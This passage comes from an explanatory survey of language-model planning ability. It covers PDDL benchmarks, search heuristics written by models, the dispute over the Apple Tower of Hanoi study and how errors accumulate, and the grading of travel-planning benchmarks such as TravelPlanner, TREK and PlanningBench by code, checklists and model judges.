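The test accepts any valid plan. It does not cover optimal planning (where the plan must be the shortest), temporal planning (where actions take time) or numeric planning (with quantities such as fuel). Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on these 360 tasks, but they would probably score higher.

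Newer models have been tested on a related task, translating English descriptions into PDDL for a planner to solve. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came close to the maximum score on most ordinary PDDL problems when scored on whether the files worked. With PDDL 2.1, the extension for time and numbers, the files usually still worked but often did not match the structure of the reference problem, which means a planner can produce a valid plan for the wrong problem.

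### Letting the model guide a search

A model can write a *heuristic* instead of the plan itself. This is a small program that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A search program then uses the estimates to explore the most promising states first. Since the search program only applies legal actions, a poor heuristic makes the search slower but can't make the plan invalid.

A public leaderboard tests this approach on the same eight domains, with 90 tasks each. A model writes 25 heuristics for each domain, and only the one that does best on training tasks is tested. GPT-5's heuristics solved 450 of the 720 tasks, compared with 396 for LAMA and 448 for the strongest classical planner on the list. GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 327 (45%), but the same model solved only 6% of the tasks in the other study, where it had to write the plans itself. This gap is far too large to come mainly from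 differences in the tasks or from choosing the best of 25 heuristics, so writing out a long plan correctly and writing useful code are evidently different skills.

The same idea works for optimal planning. If a heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost, a suitable search can guarantee that its plan has the lowest possible cost. In *LeanPlan* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a heuristic for each of thirteen domains, along with a machine-checked proof that it was admissible. The resulting planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, solved 221. On 270 tasks from three domains that had never been public, it solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51, so memorised solutions can't explain the lead.

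This result weakens the case that language models are of no use in optimal planning. But it reflects the whole system's performance, because a search program still finds every plan.

### Acting step by step, and goals that can't be reached

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether popular ways of prompting a model, or of building an agent around it, improve its planning. They wrote 50 tasks in five domains, including ten tasks with no solution. They described the tasks in English and used a hidden PDDL version to check whether each action was legal. Four models, including the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, tried every task with six prompting methods and three agent designs. The models wrote a complete plan under the prompting methods and acted step by step under the agent designs.

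The best of 24 combinations of model and prompt solved 78% of the 40 solvable tasks, or about 31, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 88%. Selecting the best result slightly inflates this figure. Asking the model to reason step by step raised some scores by up to 20 points, but no improvement was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The more elaborate methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a plain prompt, with no clear gain.

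When the models acted step by step, none solved more than 40%. An agent could ask for the current state at any time, and an illegal action ended the attempt. This version should not be harder, as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove, because an agent can request the full task description, work out a complete plan as before, and then carry it out one action at a time. The limit on requests and actions left enough room for this. For a task whose shortest plan has ten steps, the agent was allowed 30 requests and actions in total, and it needed only 25 to read the description, check the state before every action and submit.

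The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most failed attempts ended with an illegal action. GPT-4 Turbo had done much better planning multi-agent routes step by step, but there a checker caught its mistakes before they took effect and let it try again. The two results suggest that being able to retry helped more than working in smaller steps.

The models recognised fewer than 10% of the unsolvable tasks. They almost never called a solvable task impossible either, so they seem to have had a strong tendency to produce a plan whatever the problem. Measuring this tendency requires tasks that have been proved impossible. VAL can't provide that proof, because it can only show that a particular plan fails, not that every possible plan would.

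## Long plans and the dispute over collapsing accuracy

A single illegal step makes a plan invalid, so a model that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long problems. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the accuracy of reasoning models on four puzzles fell to zero as the puzzles grew. The report started a dispute over whether the models had reached a limit of reasoning or the test had mostly measured something else.

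### How errors add up

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, a plan of L steps is right with probability pᴸ. At 99% accuracy per step, a plan of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve for the length at which the success rate falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps allows plans ten times as long.

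The Tower of Hanoi shows how abrupt the effect can be. The solver must move a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so its length roughly doubles with each extra disk.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
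| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 1.7% |

In the third column, adding three disks lowers the success rate from 73% to 8%, although the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself, but a reasoning model may find and fix a mistake before it answers. Some mistakes also don't make the plan fail, because the model can undo a legal move in the wrong direction and the checker accepts detours.

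The formula also assumes that errors are independent. If they aren't, the true success rate can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right across many 100-step plans. If it always fails at step 60 and nowhere else, none of its plans are valid. If it instead gets every step wrong in one plan out of every 100 and makes no errors in the rest, 99% of its plans are valid.

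### The Apple study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could vary:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, as above.
- **Checker Jumping.** In a row of cells, n red checkers and n blue ones have to swap sides, with one empty cell between them. A checker can only move forward, by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The shortest solution has (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four checkers of each colour.
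- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, a version of the block-stacking problem.

The tests mainly compared models with and without reasoning, using two modes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator carried out every plan move by move. Any valid solution to the Tower of Hanoi counted, however long.

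On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles. On large ones, every model scored zero. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks and none with nine.

The reasoning models also wrote longer working as the puzzles grew, but close to the size where accuracy reached zero, the working became shorter, although most of the token limit was still unused. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. The error formula does not explain the shortening, because it treats every step alike and does not include effort.

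A model that fails all 25 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 13%, based on the 95% Wilson interval. Failing every attempt at several consecutive problem sizes is stronger evidence that the success rate is very low.

Some readers drew very strong conclusions, as in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. Lawrence Chan urged caution in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, because earlier work had reported similar limits and several of those limits had since shrunk as models got larger.

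### Puzzles without a solution

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the paper a joke filled with errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus used those errors to dismiss the reply. But one of its objections was correct and led to a change in the original study.

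River Crossing with a boat for two or three people has a solution only if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the number of seats. A boat for three can therefore carry at most five pairs across. Shojaee and colleagues used that boat for six or more pairs and counted every attempt as a failure. A solvability check before testing would have shown that these puzzles were impossible.

Lawsen also writes that models scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but gives no example of a model recognising this. Probably few did, since models rarely recognised unsolvable tasks in the PDDL tests.

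In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the instances with six or more pairs and argued that their finding stands. Most models already fail at three pairs, where 11 crossings are enough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed this puzzle, yet it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Length can't explain its failure in one printed example with only two pairs, where it reports nonexistent rule violations in its working and then misses a real one in its final answer.

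However, this instance is at the limit of what can be solved, since a boat for two can get at most three pairs across. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with another model of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable instances and running each ten times. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, including this instance. With a boat for four, it reliably solved instances with as many as 100 pairs. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three.

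The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and repeating this until everyone is over takes 197 crossings and never separates an actor from their agent. A boat for three can't hold two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and keep track of who is left with whom. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that five pairs is the hardest case because larger groups have more possible solutions. But by their own rule, larger groups have no solution with a boat for three, so that explanation can't be right for that boat.

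Lawsen found another mismatch between prompt and checker. The Blocks World prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, which is NP-hard to find, while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the instruction would have been working on a harder problem than the one the simulator checked. The prompt in the revised paper requires only a sequence of moves.

### Answers that are too long to write

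Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a solution for 12 disks takes around 41,000 tokens and one for 13 disks around 82,000. No model could have written out the 13-disk solution within the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all instances with more than 12 disks.

The limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, where the move list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven disks, but only by assuming that the model had to repeat the whole list after every move. The second version drops that assumption and suggests that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model broke off its list and wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

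Shojaee and colleagues answered this by looking at where the plans first went wrong, and found real errors long before length became a problem. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks, within the first 100 of 1,023.

The position of the errors is also evidence against the simplest form of the error model. If the first error comes at move 40 on average, the model gets about 97.5% of moves right. At that rate it should fail more than half of its five-disk attempts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. So moves must have become less reliable as disks were added, perhaps because there was more to keep track of.

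Another suggestion was that random sampling causes the errors, since every extra move is another chance to pick a wrong token. Shojaee and colleagues therefore ran R1 at temperature zero, which removes nearly all the randomness, and it failed at eight disks instead of nine. This makes sampling an unlikely cause, but a model can also make mistakes at temperature zero, and the chance of making at least one still grows with the number of moves.

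Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal, much like GPT-4 Turbo's agents in the maze. Because each request was short, the output limit can't be the main cause, but accumulated errors could still be, since one bad move ruined the whole attempt.

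### Asking for a program, or supplying the method

Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints all 32,767 moves of the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy was very high and the answers took fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for proper statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard textbook material and very likely in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They compare their test to a maths exam in which students have to integrate by hand. Chan, quoted by The Decoder, asks in return why anyone should judge the model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. Both positions make sense because they concern different levels of help. Tools can make a large difference even for newer models. Srivastava and colleagues report that without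 tools, overall accuracy on their generated problems fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44% for the small GPT-5-nano.

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still fell to zero at about the same problem sizes. They found this striking because following a method should be easier than finding one.

The result for the Tower of Hanoi is less surprising than it seems, because the models probably knew the method already and the prompt did not make the answer any shorter. For Checker Jumping, the supplied algorithm is a search that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. A model that follows it still has to find the solution and write down many failed attempts on the way. This experiment therefore can't show that models fail to execute a known solution to that puzzle.

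### Later measurements of long tasks

Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for a running total as new words came in. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but more than half of its runs had made an error within 15 turns.

Part of the decline came from the model's own mistakes. Planting wrong totals in the conversation lowered accuracy at turn 100, and planting more of them lowered it further. Larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were not affected, even when all the earlier totals were wrong.

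The researchers then measured how many words a reasoning model could add up in one answer with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple error model, these results correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step corresponds to a task about 18 times as long. Addition is less constrained than planning, though, because the numbers can be added in any order and no step is illegal.

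Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that pᴸ fits real error rates badly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks with 200,000 prompts. In their explanation, a model gives a little weight to irrelevant parts of the text at every step. These small disturbances build up, and a wrong token appears only once their total crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a noise rate, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to

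accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares it with the independent model, with both set to 50% at the same length.

| Length | Independent errors | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 84% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 71% | 94% |
| Same | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 25% | 16% |
| Four times | 6% | 4% |

Accuracy stays near 100% for longer and then drops faster, which looks more like a sudden collapse even though only the accumulated noise changes at the threshold.

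One of the eight tasks was the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks. The prompt gave a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 6 is 110, so the second-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell towards zero as the number of requested moves grew, and the formula fitted the decline. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the decline comes from small errors accumulating, not from a failure of reasoning. The good fit is only indirect evidence for that explanation, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again when the prompt forced the model to use a fixed method, so the model may have been switching methods between short and long numbers.

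In some puzzles, a few particular steps cause most of the failures. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the optimal strategy and asked for one move per request, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, most moves were almost free of errors, but with 12 or more checkers per colour, o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also had moves it got wrong that often, at 15 checkers per colour. Different models tended to fail on different moves.

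Asking a model several times and taking the majority answer works well when errors are rare and scattered, but it lowers accuracy on these hard moves. If a model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time, that move wins a majority vote among 101 answers about 98% of the time.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, first asks the model for the next move several times. If the answers disagree, it asks for the next eight moves instead, starting from both the current position and the one before, and discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made. It then takes a vote on the next move. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to a visible contradiction a few steps later. With 12 checkers per colour, o4-mini succeeded in 0% of runs with single answers, 16% with voting and 56% with LEAD. GPT-5.2 with LEAD solved 80% of runs with 17 checkers per colour, which takes 323 moves.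 The models in the Apple study had failed at about 24 moves, but they were not given the strategy or asked for one move at a time, and there was no voting. The gain therefore comes from the whole procedure as well as the newer model.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro gave valid answers in about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels. Incomplete or unreadable answers, which the study counted separately from wrong ones, made up almost none of GPT-5 Pro's results but nearly half of Kimi K2's.

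The published program for checking Checker Jumping plans tests whether a jump passes over a piece, but not whether that piece is the other colour, so it can accept illegal plans. In Sudoku, only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro succeeded at the easiest level, and no model succeeded at a higher one. These failures may be due more to the required format, a string of 81 characters, than to the puzzle.

The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on the Apple puzzles. The models that scored zero at eight or nine disks are now far behind them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer among the newest models, wrote valid plans of several hundred steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

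### Interpreting a score of zero

A score of zero on solvable puzzles shows that a model, with a given prompt and token limit, rarely or never writes a valid plan of that size. That may be all that matters to someone who wants to use the plans directly, but the score doesn't show why the plans fail. A model can score zero because it lacks a correct method, or because it has one but makes an error about once in every hundred moves, fails at one hard move or stops before the plan is complete.

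A tester can separate these causes by taking positions from the middle of a correct solution, asking the model for the next move, and using its accuracy to calculate pᴸ for the full plan. If the model gets 99% of these moves right, it should solve about 8% of puzzles with 255 moves, and 25 failures in 25 attempts would happen by chance about one time in seven. If it gets 99.9% right, it should solve 77%, and 25 straight failures would need another explanation, such as a hard move that the sample missed or a first error that makes later ones more likely.

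It also helps to vary answer length and difficulty separately, for example by asking for the first 50 moves with six, eight and ten disks. Since the answer length stays the same, it can't explain a drop in accuracy as disks are added.

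## Rule checks compared with grading by people and by models

Most plans that people ask for have fewer exact rules than grid routes or PDDL problems. A program can test whether a holiday stays within its budget, but the holiday should also suit the people who go on it. Travel planning is therefore a useful middle case, and researchers have graded it with code, checklists and open judgement.

### Three ways to grade the same trip

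Suppose a couple wants a three-day trip for at most €1,000. A model proposes return flights for €260 per person, two nights in a room at €150 per night, and meals for €35 per person per day. The plan gives the total as €980, within the budget, but the items add up to €1,030.

A program that checks the budget rule looks up the prices, adds them and rejects the plan. The sentence about the €980 doesn't affect the result because the program never reads it.

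In checklist grading, a language model gets the plan and a list of requirements for this particular trip, such as a cost of at most €1,000, and marks each one as met or not met. It marks the cost requirement correctly if it adds up the prices itself rather than relying on the plan's incorrect total of €980.

In an open judgement, a person or a model reads the plan and rates it as a whole, or on broad qualities such as usefulness. A grader who likes a travel plan's description of the old town may never add up the prices, but may notice that the flight home leaves at 5 a.m., which no rule forbids.

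| | Coded rules | Checklist applied by a model | Open judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Exact rules, data such as prices, a plan in a fixed format | A list of requirements for each problem, a capable model | A person or model, and some instructions |
| Typical errors | Missing or badly chosen rules, misread plans | Missing items, overlooked violations, met items marked as unmet | Overlooked details, a preference for fluent or long answers |
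| Cost | High to set up, almost nothing per plan | Moderate to set up, at least one model call per plan | Low to set up, high per plan if people do it |
| Repeatability | Same verdict every time | Varies with the model, the prompt and the software | Varies between graders |

Rule checks are meaningfully more repeatable than grading by models. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered a simple yes-or-no question about each of 269 rules: whether a summary of an agent's work had kept it. They agreed on 88.8% of the rules. Two correct programs applying the same test would have agreed on all 269.

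### TravelPlanner and TREK

TravelPlanner, which Xie and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to define a good trip in code. An agent searches databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions and writes a multi-day itinerary. Scripts then check it against two groups of constraints. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) explains that "hard" constraints come from the traveller's request and include a budget cap, room rules and dietary restrictions. "Common-sense" constraints apply to every trip.

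The itinerary lists the city, transport, meals and hotel for each day, so most rules are simple to write. For the budget, the script looks up each price, multiplies it by the number of travellers or rooms, and compares the total with the cap. For dates and places, it checks that no day has gaps, that the travellers eat and sleep in the city they are in that day, and that they meet each hotel's minimum stay. Another common-sense rule forbids eating at the same restaurant twice. Most people like some variety, but the script applies the rule the same way every time, so it also rejects a good plan in which a family returns to a restaurant the children loved.

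The test reports several pass rates, which *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) also uses. The "micro" rate is the share of individual constraints that the plans meet, and the final pass rate is the share of plans that meet all of them. The two can differ widely. If each of 100 plans has ten constraints and breaks exactly one, the micro rate is 90% and the final pass rate is zero.

In 2024, an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had a final pass rate of 0.6% on TravelPlanner. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters met 80.8% of the constraints on average, and that 28.9% of its plans met all of them. If each plan faced ten constraints and failures were independent, only about 12% of plans would be fully valid, so the failures must be concentrated in some of the plans. After reinforcement learning on 300 other planning problems,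 the model met 91.9% of the constraints, and 46.9% of its plans were fully valid. TravelPlanner has an easier version that supplies all the information at the start, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.6%.

No TravelPlanner score for a leading model of late 2026 seems to be public. A newer test, *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of what strong models can do. It uses an invented, consistent world of 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars in 375 cities. Of its 800 tasks, 267 provably have no solution. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.6, wrote a fully valid plan for 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks, and the median model did so for 6.6%.

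TREK grades plans using only coded rules, but TravelPlanner first has GPT-4 Turbo convert the agent's free text into a fixed format. A mistake in that conversion can make a good plan fail or a bad plan pass. TREK also has rules for needs that the traveller doesn't state. It defines 13 types of traveller, such as elderly people or families with children, and lists the facilities each type requires. A program then compares this list with the facilities in the plan. GPT-5.6 met these needs in only 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but it passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time.

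Each TREK task comes with a reference answer that people have reviewed and that gets full marks from the checker. This shows that a perfect score is possible, but not that the rules accept every good plan. For example, the rules could reject a hotel that suits an elderly guest for a reason that isn't on the list of facilities. Qi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that any lost points are the agent's fault and not due to strict scoring.

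Hand-written rules can be wrong. An earlier version of Qi and colleagues' TREK listed 19 pairs of traveller types that supposedly could not go together. An audit found thousands of records that suited both types in every pair, and several pairs rested on stereotypes about age or disability. The researchers dropped the list and kept only real contradictions, such as a solo traveller in a party of two.

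### PlanningBench and its checklists

Writing a separate checker for every kind of planning problem takes a lot of work. PlanningBench covers more than 30 kinds, including exam timetables, hospital rosters, power supply and evacuation. Instead of separate checkers, it gives each of its 467 problems its own list of requirements, and the language model GPT-oss-120b marks which ones each answer meets.

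| Model | Checklist items met | Plans that meet every item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 92.4% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning setting | 90.0% | 58.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.4% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.1% | 0.3% |

As in TravelPlanner, plans that meet most of the requirements often miss one. Wrong calculations and assignments caused 61% to 84% of the failures, depending on the model, while formatting errors caused at most 3.4%. A program could therefore detect most of the failures, if someone wrote one for each problem.

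Zhao and colleagues had twenty professional annotators review the problems and checklists. In the batch they audited, 86.15% of the problems needed no changes or only minor ones. The other 13.85% needed corrections to the underlying information, such as adding a missing rule. The annotators discarded no problems. Typical faults were missing checklist items and ambiguous wording, and occasionally a problem contradicted its reference answer.

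This audit checked the questions but not GPT-oss-120b's verdicts. A plan has to pass every item, so if the grader wrongly rejects 2% of the items that a plan meets, a flawless plan fails a 15-item list 26% of the time. A plan with one real error passes if the grader misses that error and marks everything else correctly. GPT-5.4 solved 63% of problems with lists of two to six items, but only 40% of those with 15 or more. Longer lists are harder to satisfy, but grader errors could explain some of the drop.

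*ANCHOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, measured its grader's accuracy. Five people labelled 480 checklist items, and the model grader agreed with the majority on 89.4% of them. Agreement was highest on items that a rule could have decided, such as whether the agent had changed only certain files. The checklist method is therefore most reliable on items where a tester could use a rule instead. Human grading also takes a lot of time. At one minute per label, the 2,400 labels from five people would take 40 hours.

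An example from PlanningBench shows how a good-looking plan can fail. A factory has three days to make 70 batches for six orders. Each day has two shifts of up to 12 batches, so there are 72 slots. Raw material arrives every morning. One model gave a clear statement of its goals, a table of shifts and a list of checks, but its plan left a slot empty on the second night and one batch of the last order unfinished. The 9 kg of material left that night was exactly enough for one batch of the fifth order. Making that batch then would have freed a later slot for the missing one.

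Zhao and colleagues also fault this plan for using 177 kg of material on the third day, when only 174 kg arrived. This seems to be a grading mistake. With the 9 kg left from the day before, 183 kg were available, and nothing in the problem suggests that leftover material expires. A short program that carried the stock over from shift to shift would have flagged the missing batch but not the material use.

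### Turning ordinary language into rules

Coded rules are of limited use if they describe the wrong problem. A request written in English must first be translated into formal rules, and language models often get the translation wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, kept the meaning of the original.

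Many bad translations into PDDL still follow its grammar. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and found that 76.3% of the PDDL problems it wrote were readable, but a planner could solve only 9.7% of those, or about 7% of the total. In one of their examples, a delivery problem lists the package, the truck, the starting point and the destination but leaves out a road, so the truck can't move even though the file is grammatical. Training on correct translations raised the solvable share of readable files to 80.1%.

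A missing road is easy to notice because the planner finds no plan. An extra road is more dangerous because the planner would return a plan that uses it, and VAL would correctly accept that plan under the rules it was given, even though the road doesn't exist. A high rate of solvable translations is therefore weak evidence that the translations are right.

Test designers can avoid most translation errors by starting from the PDDL, as Jiang and colleagues did with their templates. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the English descriptions and then compared them with the PDDL by hand. A poor description can still mislead the tested model, but it doesn't change the scoring rules, which were written first. A company whose customers write their requests in English can't start from the PDDL, so translation remains a major source of errors in practical use.

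### How well models check plans

If a model could check plans as well as VAL does, the lack of coded rules for a problem would matter less. Early results were discouraging. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans and another 500 in which misleading words replaced the usual ones. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 plans from PlanBench and compared their verdicts with the known answers. The table shows false accepts as a share of the invalid plans and false rejects as a share of the valid ones. The rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are calculated from the precision and recall that Ramani and colleagues published.

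| Grader | Plans | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld | 18.6% | 15.5% | Stechly and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Blocksworld, misleading words | 0.5% | 97.1% | Stechly and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | PlanBench | 2.9% | 32% | Ramani and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | PlanBench | 0.5% | 0.4% | Ramani and colleagues |

Accuracy alone can be deceptive when most plans are invalid. GPT-4 correctly judged 79.6% of the plans with misleading words, but 397 of the 500 plans were invalid, so a grader that rejected every plan would have been right 79.4% of the time.

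A grader's wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can also partly cancel out, making a bad grader look accurate. GPT-4 solved 34% of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems. A model grader with the error rates in the first row would have reported 41%, which is close, but about 30% of the plans it accepted would have been invalid.

GPT-5's error rates are so low that, on small problems, using it as a grader would hardly change a test's results. GPT-4o, by contrast, rejected almost a third of the valid plans. PlanBench's problems are short, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-5 would check a plan with a thousand steps.

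Ramani and colleagues had the models translate each plan into a formal description, which a conventional program then checked. They hoped this would make the verdicts more trustworthy, but it made them worse. GPT-5 produced descriptions that the program couldn't read in 6.9% of cases, its accuracy on the rest fell from 99.6% to 95.9%, and each plan took about three times as long. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 52%. The program applied its rules exactly, but it could check only the model's translation, not the original plan.

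Researchers have also had models check and improve their own plans. Stechly and colleagues let GPT-4 criticise and revise its Blocksworld plans for up to 15 rounds, which raised its success rate from 40% to 55%. When VAL supplied the criticism instead, the rate rose to 87%. When the problems used misleading words, self-criticism lowered GPT-4's success rate from 4% to zero, because it kept rejecting the few valid plans it had found.

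Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) got much better results with models from 2024 in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. Self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68% to 89.5%. They used VAL only to grade the final plans. Their prompt listed the preconditions and effects of every action and told the model to test each action in order and write down the resulting state, which is essentially what VAL does. The setup also differed in other ways, such as using PDDL instead of English and giving more examples, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference in results. Even so, the study shows that models of that generation could usefully check their own plans.

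A model's review is much less useful if the reviewer has no new information. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had a copy of the acting model review every action before it took effect. The reviewer received the same history as the actor and could not look up the current state. Illegal actions ended 66% of attempts with the reviewer and 67% without it. The reviews also used up the limited number of calls, so 15% of attempts ran out of time, compared with 0.6% without the reviewer.

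Model graders differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) tested them on plans for household tasks. DeepSeek R1 was almost always right when it reported an error, but it missed about a third of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found 85% to 90% of them, but up to a fifth of its objections were wrong. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of following instructions in long conversations, found that models are better at recognising violations than at confirming that an answer complies. However, it labelled answers as compliant because the models that wrote them had been told to comply, so some of the rejections it counted as mistakes may have been correct.

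### Which plans a transformer can learn to check

In a theoretical study, *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) examined whether a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from short plans to check longer ones. They found that this depends on how the actions change the facts, which helps explain why some plans are harder for models to check than others.

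In the delivery truck example, every drive action removes the truck from one town and puts it in another, so counting arrivals and departures is enough to tell whether the truck is at B after 500 actions. If it started elsewhere, it is at B when it has arrived there once more than it has left. Transformers are good at this kind of counting because they can combine information from the whole text at once. Counting works whenever each listed effect actually changes something, a property that Sarrof and colleagues call *well-formed*. Blocksworld has this property. Counting also works in *delete-free* problems, where facts can become true but never false. In these problems, a fact holds if it was true at the start or if any action has made it true.

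Counting how many actions add or remove a fact doesn't reliably show whether the fact is true at the end of a plan if an action can leave it unchanged. Suppose one action puts a red ball in a bag and another takes all the red balls out. If the bag already contains a red ball, adding one doesn't change the fact that it contains a red ball. After "add, add, remove", there are more additions than removals, but the bag has no red balls. The model has to find the last action that affected the fact, and transformers tend not to learn a way of doing this that still works on longer plans.

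*Conditional effects*, where the result of an action depends on the current state, can be harder still. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light turns it and each of its neighbours on if off, and off if on. To check a plan, the model has to work out whether each light is affected by an odd or even number of presses, which is another task that transformers tend not to learn for longer inputs.

Sarrof and colleagues proved that, under an idealised model of training, transformers can learn to check plans longer than those they were trained on, even with more objects, in every well-formed or delete-free domain. They also proved that this is not to be expected in some domains with ordinary PDDL actions and in some with conditional effects. They then trained small networks on plans with 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans with up to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed and delete-free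 versions, fell with length in the version with redundant actions, and was no better than guessing for Lights Out with conditional effects.

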